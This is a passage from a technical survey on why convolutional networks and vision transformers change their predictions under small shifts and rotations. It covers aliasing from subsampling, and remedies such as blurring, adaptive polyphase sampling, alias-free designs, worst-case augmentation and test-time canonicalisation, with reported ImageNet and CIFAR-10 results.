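Let $r(x)$ be the response of a feature detector at position $x$. If the image shifts by $\delta$, the new response is $r(x-\delta)$, and its sum over all positions is

$$\sum_x r(x-\delta)=\sum_x r(x)$$

because both sides add up the same numbers in a different order. This proof, which Azulay and Weiss give, covers any number of convolutional layers. It also allows nonlinear steps that treat every position alike, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The shift must be circular, or the object must stay inside the frame on a blank background. Nothing in the proof depends on training, so the invariance would hold even for pictures unlike any in the training set.

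The proof doesn't hold for most networks because they subsample. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second position along each axis, which saves computation and lets later layers cover more of the picture. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group. Max-pooling the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal shifts by one position, each pair contains a 0 and a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the average output doubles from 0.5 to 1.

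A shift of two positions would not have changed the average. In a deep network, exact invariance requires the shift to be a multiple of the product of all the strides. Azulay and Weiss put this product at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance holds for only one in $60^2=3{,}600$ shifts. Accuracy follows the same pattern in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, where VGG-based networks with global averaging do best when the shift matches the pooling stride and worse in between.

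### When invariance survives subsampling

A row of 32 pixels can hold up to 16 cycles. Keeping every second pixel leaves 16 samples, which can hold only 8. Gratings with more than 8 cycles turn into coarser ones, which is called aliasing. For example, a grating of 12 cycles becomes one of 4. A grating of 16 cycles, which alternates between light and dark at every pixel, becomes constant. It is all light if the kept pixels fall on the light stripes, and all dark after a one-pixel shift.

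The sampling theorem gives the condition for avoiding this: the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. The samples then determine the whole signal, and interpolation can recover the values in between. Azulay and Weiss call a feature map "shiftable" if this is possible, that is, if

$$r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$$

where the $x_i$ are the positions that subsampling keeps and $B$ is a fixed interpolation function. Summing over all positions gives

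$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

where $K$ is the same for every kept position. The sum over the kept positions is therefore a fixed fraction of the full sum, which a shift doesn't change.

In practice, whether a detector meets the condition depends on how sharply it responds. Suppose a detector for dogs' noses responds only when a nose is exactly at the centre of its field of view. With a stride of 2, it responds to a nose on an even pixel but misses the same nose on an odd one. A detector whose response fades gradually over several pixels produces the same total response in both cases.

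The condition is stricter than necessary to keep a single average unchanged. Immediately after a stride of 2 along one axis, only the grating that alternates at every pixel can change the average. Other aliased frequencies change it later, when the network subsamples again or applies a nonlinearity.

### Why blurring isn't enough

Signal engineers avoid aliasing by blurring before they subsample. Azulay and Weiss use a single bright spot to show why this doesn't fully work in a neural network. They blur the spot with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second value, then set every value below 5 to zero.

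| Step | Spot in fourth place | Sum | Spot in third place | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blurred | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Subsampled | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Thresholded | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

With blurring, the two sets of samples have the same sum after subsampling, but their sums differ after the threshold is applied. Both sets come from the same smooth bump, and only one includes its peak. (An ordinary ReLU would subtract the 5 and leave 1 instead of 6, though the sums would still differ.) Azulay and Weiss give a similar example with an ideal low-pass filter, so a better blur doesn't solve the problem. How much a shift matters depends on the weights and thresholds the network has learned.

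### How often the label changes

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with six pretrained networks. They made each pair of nearly identical pictures in one of four ways:

1. **Crop.** Take a random square from the photograph, enlarge or shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels, and move the square diagonally by one pixel.
2. **Black frame.** Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random in a black 224-pixel frame, and move it by one pixel.
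3. **Filled frame.** Do the same, but fill the frame with colours blended from the photograph.
4. **Resizing.** Keep the small photograph in place in the black frame and enlarge it by one pixel.

The table gives the share of images whose predicted label changed. Keras and PyTorch are software libraries that supply their own trained versions of each network.

| Network | Crop | Black frame |
|---|---|---|
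| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

These failures occur under one fixed change, without a search for the most damaging shift. The failure rates of the two ResNet-50 versions differ by more than chance would explain in a sample of 1,000, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the rate. Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the top label's probability changed, to check that the label changes didn't all come from near-ties between two labels. In the black frame, it changed by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points for the PyTorch networks.

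Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the features of intermediate layers. Shifting the crop by one pixel changed fewer than 5% of the predictions based on early layers, and a larger share of those based on deeper layers. This fits the subsampling explanation, but deeper features have also passed through more nonlinear steps, which could contribute to the instability.

### What photographers leave out

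Standard training shows a network random crops of each photograph, so it is as likely to see a picture as a copy shifted by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that the network does learn to ignore such shifts, but only for pictures like those in its training set. Training rewards correct answers on the training images, and a network can learn to give those without its predictions staying stable when other images are shifted.

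ImageNet's photographs also tend to frame their subjects in similar ways. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in the Tibetan terrier class and found that nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. Tests on the other classes also showed strong biases toward certain positions and sizes. Training on these pictures therefore gives a network few examples of terriers that are small and off-centre.

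To test this account, they scored how typical each picture was by comparing its ResNet-50 features with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. They used the crop test, which resembles training. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label for the most typical pictures, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. This relationship was almost the same for all three networks they tested.

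This is a correlation, and unusual pictures also tend to get low-confidence predictions, which a tiny change can alter. Azulay and Weiss tested this and found that a network's confidence predicted the instability of other networks less well than typicality did. They also varied the framing of the same pictures. A one-pixel change altered about 10% of predictions when the embedded photograph was about 220 pixels wide, and about 30% for the newer networks when it was about 100 pixels wide. That comparison is also imperfect, because one pixel is a larger part of a small picture and shrinking removes detail.

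Framing and subsampling together cause the instability. A network that subsamples has to learn stability from examples, but one without subsampling would be stable however unusual the picture. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10 and tested it on shrunken pictures in black frames, at sizes it had never seen. Shifts didn't change its output at all, and its accuracy of about 80% was similar to that of a matching network with subsampling.

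### Blurring before subsampling

Removing subsampling requires too much computation for large images. Zhang estimates that in a VGG network it would multiply the computation in successive groups of layers by 4, 16, 64 and 256. Blurring adds much less computation. The largest blur Zhang tested made VGG about 12% slower on CIFAR-10.

Zhang's method splits max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling, and adds a blur between them. Shifting the input only shifts the result of the first step, but it can change which values subsampling keeps. In the earlier example, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same average. For a convolution with a stride of 2, the network computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, and then blurs and subsamples.

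The table gives Zhang's ImageNet results with the 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 blur. Consistency here is the share of images that get the same label in two randomly shifted crops.

| Network | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Consistency, before | Consistency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.6% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
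| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

Zhang's blur didn't reduce accuracy, even though blurring discards information. It raised ResNet-50's consistency by 2.1 points, compared with only 0.6 points from doubling the number of layers, but it removed only about a fifth of the inconsistent predictions. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small pictures placed in frames, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the predicted labels.

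Results were better on CIFAR-10, where the same blur raised a VGG network's consistency from 88.1% to 96.3% with circular shifts and no shifted images in training. When Zhang let the network adjust the blur during training, starting from the same weights, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% in networks trained on shifted images. Ordinary training doesn't directly reward stability, so it won't necessarily preserve a blur that provides it. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) instead has the network predict a separate blur for each part of the picture, so it can smooth some areas more than others.

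### Letting the content choose the grid

A stride of 2 can keep any of four sets of pixels, depending on whether it starts at an even or odd row and column. Ordinary networks always keep the same set. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) instead uses adaptive polyphase sampling, which keeps the set with the largest norm.

For example, taking alternate values splits the row 1, 5, 2, 0 into 1, 2 and 5, 0. After a circular shift of one place, the row is 0, 1, 5, 2, which splits into 0, 5 and 1, 2. An ordinary network keeps the first half each time, so the sum changes from 3 to 5. The adaptive method keeps the half containing the 5, so the sum is 5 both times. Because the selected values differ only in position, a ReLU treats them the same way, and the method avoids the problem with blurring.

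With circular padding, a ResNet-18 using this method was 100% consistent under circular shifts on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, compared with 90.9% and 80.4% for the ordinary version. Accuracy on unshifted pictures rose by about 2 percentage points on both datasets. Chaman and Dokmanić found perfect consistency even before training, which confirms that the consistency comes from the architecture.

The guarantee also holds for unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10 test images turned upside down, the consistency of a network with blurring fell from 98.2% to 89.2%, while the adaptive network stayed at 100%. The adaptive network's accuracy on those images was only 44.8%, so its predictions were often wrong even though they didn't change when the image shifted. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) describes a method that keeps the guarantee but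 learns from data which set of pixels to select.

The guarantee doesn't cover crop shifts, which bring new content in at the border. This content changes the first layer's responses slightly, and each later layer spreads the difference further into the picture. On CIFAR-10 pictures with a border of zeros and a randomly placed crop window, the adaptive ResNet-18 was 95.1% consistent, the same as an ordinary ResNet-18 with the 5-pixel blur. Combining the two methods raised consistency to 96.3%.

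Shifts by a fraction of a pixel aren't covered either. They create brightness values that weren't in any of the original four sets.

### Alias-free networks

An alias-free network treats each feature map as samples of a smooth, continuous signal and is designed to keep every step faithful to that signal. Nonlinear steps make this difficult because they create new high frequencies. The network therefore moves the map to a finer grid before the nonlinear step, since a finer grid can represent some of those frequencies. It then applies a low-pass filter and returns the map to the original grid.

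Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, extend this approach from convolutional networks to a vision transformer. They had to redesign attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different patches. Standard attention compares every patch with every other and turns the scores into weights with a nonlinear function, the softmax, which isn't equivariant to fractional shifts. Michaeli and Soudry start from an existing transformer, XCiT, that compares channels instead. A channel is one entry of every patch's feature vector, so it forms a map over the picture. For channels $K_i$ and $V_j$, the comparison is

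$$\sum_n K_i[n]\,V_j[n]$$

where $n$ runs over the patches. Shifting the image multiplies the Fourier transforms of both channels by the same phase factors, which cancel in this sum. The comparison is therefore invariant, and the network can safely apply any function to it, including a softmax. Using the results as weights to mix channels gives new channels that still shift with the image.

They also removed the position encoding, which tells a transformer where each patch lies, and replaced the usual per-patch normalisation with one that uses a common scale for the whole image. The table gives ImageNet results for both sizes of XCiT under circular shifts. Worst-case accuracy is measured over 169 shifts, in half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels in each direction.

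| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel | Consistency, half-pixel | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, ordinary | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 52.9% |
| Nano, adaptive polyphase | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.5% |
| Small, ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| Small, adaptive polyphase | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 78.2% |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% |

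The alias-free networks match the accuracy of the ordinary ones and are nearly as stable under half-pixel shifts as under whole-pixel ones. Their stability falls slightly short of 100% because their nonlinear function, the GELU, creates frequencies too high for any finite grid to represent. A polynomial would avoid this because it can raise a signal's highest frequency only by a limited factor (squaring at most doubles it). But Michaeli and Soudry found that polynomials made the transformer much less accurate.

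Stability required more training time. Training the small alias-free network took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the ordinary version and 98 for adaptive polyphase sampling. Most of the extra time was spent moving feature maps between grids.

The alias-free network also had the best worst-case accuracy under crop shifts among the transformers tested, although its design offers no guarantee for such shifts. An ordinary ViT-Base lost the most accuracy under crop shifts but did surprisingly well under fractional shifts with bilinear interpolation. Those fractional shifts also blur the image, so the two results measure slightly different things.

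### Moving the crop window

Shifman and Weiss measured how well networks handle crop shifts, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an image as stable only if no one-pixel shift of the crop window changed the result. They applied this test separately to the predicted label and to the nearest neighbour, the picture out of 1,300 in the same class whose features best matched those of the crop.

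| Network | Accuracy | Label stable, 1 pixel | Neighbour stable, 1 pixel | Label stable, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 86.45% | 46.33% | 69.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 94.35% | 65.58% | 85.65% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 85.37% | 57.01% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 93.45% | 62.42% | 84.16% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 74.91% | 97.28% | 89.77% | 87.67% |

DINOv2's predicted label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 93.45% of images, but its nearest neighbour stayed the same for only 62.42%. The lower figure may be less serious than it sounds, because all the candidate neighbours belong to the same class. Several may match the image almost equally well, so a tiny change in the features can reorder them. A change of neighbour matters for image search and other systems that use the features directly, but much less for someone who only needs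 the label.

The alias-free convolutional network, designed for circular shifts, was the most stable by every measure in the table. But a one-pixel crop shift could change its predicted label for 2.7% of images, and it was 9 points less accurate than DINOv2.

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP trained on far more images than ConvNeXt-L, which trained only on ImageNet, but neither was more stable. These results give little support to some researchers' argument that very large training sets will produce this kind of robustness without special architectures. However, the networks also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

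### Position inside the features

A network that is stable under small shifts can still respond differently to the same object on the left and right of a picture. Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, placed 200 cut-out objects at every possible position on a white background, producing 6.5 million pictures. They then compared the features for the same object at different positions. In ordinary convolutional networks, the similarity rose and fell in a fine grid pattern. Zhang's blurring removed or greatly weakened the grid, but the similarity still changed gradually from one side of the picture to the other.

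A linear classifier could predict the object's position from the features. With the larger cut-outs, it distinguished left from right with 99.2% accuracy using ResNet-50's final layer, and 99.0% using the blurred version. It distinguished top from bottom with about 89% accuracy for both. Borders are a likely source of this information, because the padding around a picture gives a convolutional network fixed reference points. Position information in the features doesn't necessarily change the label, but later layers could use it.

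The patch grid is one of two further sources of position effects in transformers. Cutting a picture into separate 16-pixel patches is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a transformer subsamples in one step, while a convolutional network does so over several. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right moves a column of pixels from each patch into the next. In one of Shifman and Weiss's examples, the probability DINOv2 assigns to the correct label oscillates as the crop moves, and they attribute this to the patches.

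Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, averaged a network's outputs over four placements of the patch grid, half a patch apart, to measure how much the placement matters. The network had to label every pixel of a street scene and was scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Averaging raised a DINOv3 network's score from 52.90 to 53.53. Averaging over four ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave 53.22, so about half of the gain came from averaging over shifts of any kind. The effect is small, and Ercan didn't test the method on classifying whole images.

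Position encoding is the other source of the change. A shift by exactly one patch leaves the contents of most patches intact but still gives them new position codes. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of these codes in the final features. They used microscope images of uniform materials, in which no direction is special, and fitted linear formulas to predict each patch's position from its final features. For DINOv2, the formulas explained at least 80% of the variation in position. The values in some channels formed little more than a smooth ramp across the image, regardless of its content.

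DINOv3 had the same bias, although its encoding describes only the relative positions of patches. The bias was much weaker in networks trained with labels or captions, such as DeiT and CLIP, so the encoding alone can't explain it. Pawlowsky and colleagues reduced the bias by replacing the encoding with a penalty on attention between distant patches, then retraining the network to reproduce its old features. They measured distance as if opposite edges of the picture touched. The new features were more uniform and did about as well as the old ones on standard pixel-labelling tests.

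Removing position information helps on some datasets and hurts on others. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (Bruintjes and van Gemert, 2025) compares transformers trained with and without position encoding on several datasets. Without it, the networks did better on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, but much worse on SVHN. SVHN pictures often show several digits of a house number, and the correct label is the digit in the middle. A shift by the width of one digit therefore changes the correct answer, and a network that ignored position couldn't tell which digit to name.

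## Whether training or test-time correction removes the weakness

Training a network on rotated and shifted images makes it much better at classifying such images, but the improvement often doesn't extend beyond the range of rotations and shifts used in training. Correcting each image at test time needs no retraining, but can damage images that needed no correction. Researchers should therefore also test a remedy on ordinary images and on images altered in ways it wasn't designed to handle.

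### Random augmentation and worst-of-ten training

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, or training on transformed copies of the training images. Engstrom and colleagues applied a new random rotation and shift to each training image each time the image was used, within the same range as in their tests. This nearly solved the problem on MNIST, where worst-case accuracy rose from 26.0% to 95.8%, but had almost no effect on ImageNet.

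Worst-of-ten training is more selective about the copies the network learns from. Each time an image comes up, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw ten random combinations of rotation and shift.
2. Run the network on all ten copies and compute the loss for each.
3. Adjust the weights using only the copy with the highest loss.

Each step of worst-of-ten training takes ten forward passes, which compute predictions, and one backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Ordinary training needs one of each, so worst-of-ten training takes about six times as long.

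The extra draws matter when failures are rare. If the network misclassifies 5% of an image's transformed copies, a single random draw has a 5% chance of producing a failure, while ten draws have a 40% chance of producing at least one. When they do, the network usually trains on the failure instead of on a copy it already classifies correctly.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and under the worst of the 775 combinations of rotation and shift. The last row shows the results with a voting step added at test time.

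| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, worst case | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| Random augmentation | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-ten | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-ten with voting | 93.38% | 77.33% | 74.92% | 56.45% |

Worst-of-ten training did not reduce ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but for about three in ten of the photographs that the network classified correctly when upright, at least one combination of rotation and translation still caused an error.

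Random augmentation lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by ten points, which is odd because it draws from the same range of transformations as worst-of-ten training. Accuracy under the worst shift alone also fell, from 60.42% to 45.72%, even though the network had trained on shifts. A network trained without the usual random crops scored about the same, 45.17%, so the augmentation may have replaced those crops instead of adding to them. If so, the ImageNet comparison overstates the advantage of worst-of-ten training over random augmentation, and the ten-point advantage on CIFAR-10 is a better guide.

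With worst-of-ten training, widening the training range beyond the test's, to rotations of up to 40° and translations of up to 13% of the image's width, raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 71.15% but lowered it on ImageNet to 50.23%.

### Voting over transformed copies

In the voting step, the network classifies several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. Voting works with any trained network, but each extra copy requires another prediction.

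Taking a majority vote over rotated copies of a picture can help, because a network that fails at the picture's present angle may succeed at most nearby angles. If the network is right on 80% of the nearby copies and five are drawn independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If it is right on only 40% of them, the majority is right just 32% of the time, so voting makes a weak network less accurate.

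The CIFAR-10 results fit this. Voting lowered the standard network's ordinary accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37% and raised its worst-case accuracy to only 7.85%. After worst-of-ten training, voting improved both scores. On ImageNet, where the standard network handles random transformations better, voting raised its worst-case accuracy from 31.42% to 40.21% but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 2.8 points.

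### Penalising changed predictions

*Worst-of-ten* training asks only for the right label on the transformed copy. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the copy and the original differ. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a transformed copy $x'$, the loss becomes

$$\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

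Here $f$ gives the probabilities of all the labels, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the results below), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 95% for an upright picture of a cat and 55% for a tilted copy, it labels both correctly, but the penalty still applies because the probabilities differ. The copy can be chosen at random, or it can be the one out of ten whose predictions differ most from the original's.

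| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Random, with penalty | 89.33% | 73.50% | 96.16% | 90.69% |
| Worst-of-ten | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst-of-ten, with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

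Training with one random copy and the penalty did slightly better in the worst case than training with ten copies and no penalty, and it used a fraction of the computation. Choosing training copies with a five-step gradient search also worked well, reaching 78.93% on CIFAR-10 with a related penalty. This is surprising because gradient search misses many failures when used for testing, but a copy can be useful in training without being the worst possible one.

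Adding the penalty to worst-of-ten training lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.35 points on CIFAR-10 but did not lower it on SVHN. In theory, accuracy need not fall at all. If a transformation never changes the correct label, a classifier that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent every invariant function. Real training sets are limited, but SVHN comes closer to this ideal because its house numbers already vary in tilt.

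The experimenters chose $\lambda$ by worst-case accuracy on the test set, which somewhat inflates the penalised networks' scores. This probably explains little of their advantage, which held over a wide range of $\lambda$ values. The coarseness of the test grid probably explains little of it either, since searching 7,500 transformations instead of 775 lowered the scores only slightly in the cases checked.

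### Whether the gains carry over

All of these networks were tested on the same kinds of transformation they were trained on. Azulay and Weiss asked whether augmentation teaches a network about translation in general. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with pictures randomly shrunk and moved on a black background, or with pictures randomly enlarged and cropped. They measured how often a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label. Augmentation helped mainly with transformations within the range used in training.

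A one-pixel shift is the same operation on a small image as on a large one, so a network that had learned to ignore translation itself should have been stable on both. The border experiments described earlier also suggest that the networks had not learned this, since those trained with one kind of border did worse with another.

Yin and colleagues' experiment with fog noise showed that training on noise with the same Fourier spectrum as a corruption doesn't guarantee robustness to that corruption either. The table extends their result to all five strengths of real fog on CIFAR-10.

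| Training | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.06% | 94.84% | 93.95% | 90.72% | 74.29% |
| On fog noise | 90.90% | 87.26% | 81.20% | 71.75% | 46.26% |

The training lowered accuracy at every strength of fog, by five points in the lightest and 28 in the heaviest. Because the network did worse even in the lightest fog, part of the drop may be a general loss of accuracy, but that can't account for all 28 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because so much of a photograph's content is at low frequencies.

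Training on a mixture of corruptions transferred better to unfamiliar ones. For each of 13 corruptions, Yin and colleagues trained on the others at the same strength and tested on the one left out. Average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 85.0% for frosted-glass blur and from 82.3% to 90.2% for lowered contrast, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% for fog. Accuracy on uncorrupted images fell by less than a percentage point. The gain for frosted-glass blur is weaker evidence of transfer, because the mixture contained other kinds of blur.

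A more drastic way to stop a network from using fine detail is to put a low-pass filter permanently in front of it. On CIFAR-10, training and testing with such a filter raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 89.3%. It also lowered accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 81.9%, under reduced contrast from 82.3% to 69.2%, and on ordinary images from 96.3% to 92.4%. Jo and Bengio's training on all their filtered versions together lowered accuracy much less, but they tested it only on filters used in training.

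Architectural changes can be just as specific. The switch to global averaging in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* helps with translation but not with rotation, because rotating the image changes which feature detectors respond. Alias-free networks also get their stability from a design aimed at translation.

### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss leave the network unchanged and control which part of the picture it sees. Their method works as follows:

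1. List every crop of a fixed size. A 224-pixel image has 85 positions along each axis for a 140-pixel crop, which makes 7,225 crops.
2. Give each crop a score that depends only on its own pixels.
3. Pick the crop with the highest score, considering only crops that beat all eight of their neighbours and don't lie at the edge of the grid.
4. Classify that crop.

The score doesn't have to find the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the results and keeps only the remainder after division (a modulo operation). Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to a bright patch on a darker surround. Both versions run the network only once and add a simple calculation for each crop.

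When the camera moves slightly, most of the crops reappear with exactly the same pixels, and therefore the same scores. The choice changes only if the winning crop leaves the picture or a new crop beats it. For shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels in each direction, the crops that occur in at least one version of the picture fill a square $85+2\Delta$ positions wide. Those that occur in every version fill a square $85-2\Delta$ wide. If the winner is equally likely to lie anywhere in the larger square, the chance that every version leads to the same crop is at least

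$$\left(\frac{85-2\Delta}{85+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

This is 91% for one pixel but only 42% for nine. Actual stability can be higher, because a network often gives two different crops the same label. The guarantee depends on the winner being equally likely to be anywhere, which may not be exactly true for a real scoring function.

The table gives ImageNet results for the Mexican hat version. As before, a label or nearest neighbour counts as stable only if no allowed crop shift changes it.

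| Network | Accuracy | Neighbour stable, 1 pixel | Label stable, 1 pixel | Label stable, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 62.42% | 93.45% | 84.16% |
| DINOv2, crop selection | 82.43% | 95.14% | 98.78% | 89.45% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 65.58% | 94.35% | 85.65% |
| ConvNeXt-L, crop selection | 78.93% | 94.98% | 98.50% | 87.36% |

The random score did about as well, giving DINOv2 an accuracy of 82.66%. The selected crop covers only 39% of the picture, which lowered DINOv2's accuracy by less than two points but ConvNeXt-L's by more than four. A larger crop would preserve more accuracy but reduce stability, because there would be fewer positions to choose from.

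Crop selection clearly benefits image search, which depends on the features, but the benefit is less clear for someone who needs only the right label. Worst-case accuracy lies between ordinary accuracy and ordinary accuracy minus the share of unstable labels. For one-pixel shifts, DINOv2's worst-case accuracy is therefore between 77.6% and 84.1% without crop selection and between 81.2% and 82.4% with it. Crop selection may have raised worst-case accuracy or slightly lowered it.

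For circular shifts, the method can include crops that wrap around the edges. Every shifted version then contains the same crops, so consistency is 100%, and DINOv2 still scored 83.93% on the full validation set. All these guarantees hold only for whole-pixel shifts. A fractional shift or a small rotation changes the pixel values inside the crops, so the scores can change too.

### Turning the picture upright first

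Canonicalisation applies the same idea to rotation: convert every version of a picture to one standard version, then classify that. Singhal and colleagues try eight rotations, 45° apart, and keep the one that looks most typical to two large pretrained models. They call the score an energy, and lower is better:

$$E=\gamma_1E_{\text{CLIP}}+\gamma_2E_{\text{diff}}$$

The CLIP term is low when the picture matches one class name much better than it matches the average class name. The second term comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The method adds noise to the candidate and measures how accurately the generator predicts that noise. The prediction should be more accurate for typical pictures. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ balance the two terms.

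The table gives ImageNet accuracy. Each rotated photograph received one of the eight rotations at random, and the last column gives the accuracy the method would reach if it were always given the correct angle.

| Network | Upright | Upright, corrected | Rotated | Rotated, corrected | Rotated, angle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| ViT | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
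| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

The correction produces large gains on rotated photographs, but it also turns some upright ones the wrong way. These errors reduced accuracy most for ResNet-50 and least for CLIP, probably because CLIP handles pictures at the wrong angle better.

Correction raises overall accuracy only if enough of the pictures are rotated. If a share $q$ of them receive a random rotation and the rest are upright, ResNet-50's accuracy is $73.3-24.3q$ percent without correction and $64.4-2.0q$ percent with it. The break-even share is about 40% for ResNet-50, 35% for ViT and 22% for CLIP. Most photo collections probably contain a far smaller share of rotated pictures, so correcting every picture would lower overall accuracy.

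The obvious solution is to correct only the pictures that need it. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues distinguished upright pictures from others with 95% accuracy by comparing each picture's energy with the energies of copies rotated 90° in each direction. Skipping the pictures that don't need correction would also save computation, since the full method scores every candidate with both large models.

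Lindner and colleagues use the classifier's own features instead of a separate model. They choose the transformation that gives the picture the lowest out-of-distribution score, which measures how much it differs from the training data. On SI-Score's rotated objects, the score was the average distance to the nearest training images of the predicted class. Trying 17 rotations raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. A score based on the classifier's raw outputs raised it only to 48.3%, so the gain depended on the choice of score. Averaging the predictions over 16 rotations gave 54.9%.

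Their method applies a correction only if the picture's score $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and the corrected picture scores lower:

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}t^*(x)&\text{if }S(x)>\tau\text{ and }S(t^*(x))<S(x)\\x&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $t^*$ is the best transformation the search found. On handwritten characters and three-dimensional point clouds, this gate preserved most of the accuracy on unaltered inputs but reduced the gain on transformed ones, because it skipped some that needed correcting. Choosing $\tau$ requires validation data with the expected transformations, so the user still has to know roughly which transformations to expect.

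Retraining can give much higher accuracy than test-time correction when the transformations are known in advance. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, Lindner and colleagues combined rotations across the full 360 degrees with shearing and resizing. Correcting every input gave 56.1% accuracy on transformed characters and 64.4% on unaltered ones. A network trained on transformed characters scored 82.1% and 83.2%.

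Test-time correction can also do better than training on rotated images. On rotated CIFAR-10, Singhal and colleagues' method gave ResNet-50 95.6% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for training on rotated images. The large models their method uses were pretrained on a great many upright photographs, which helps with photographs of animals and vehicles but may help much less with handwriting.

### Building rotation into the network

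A rotation-equivariant network gets its stability from its architecture. The simplest kind uses rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. These form a group because doing one after another always gives one of the four, and each can be undone by one of the four.

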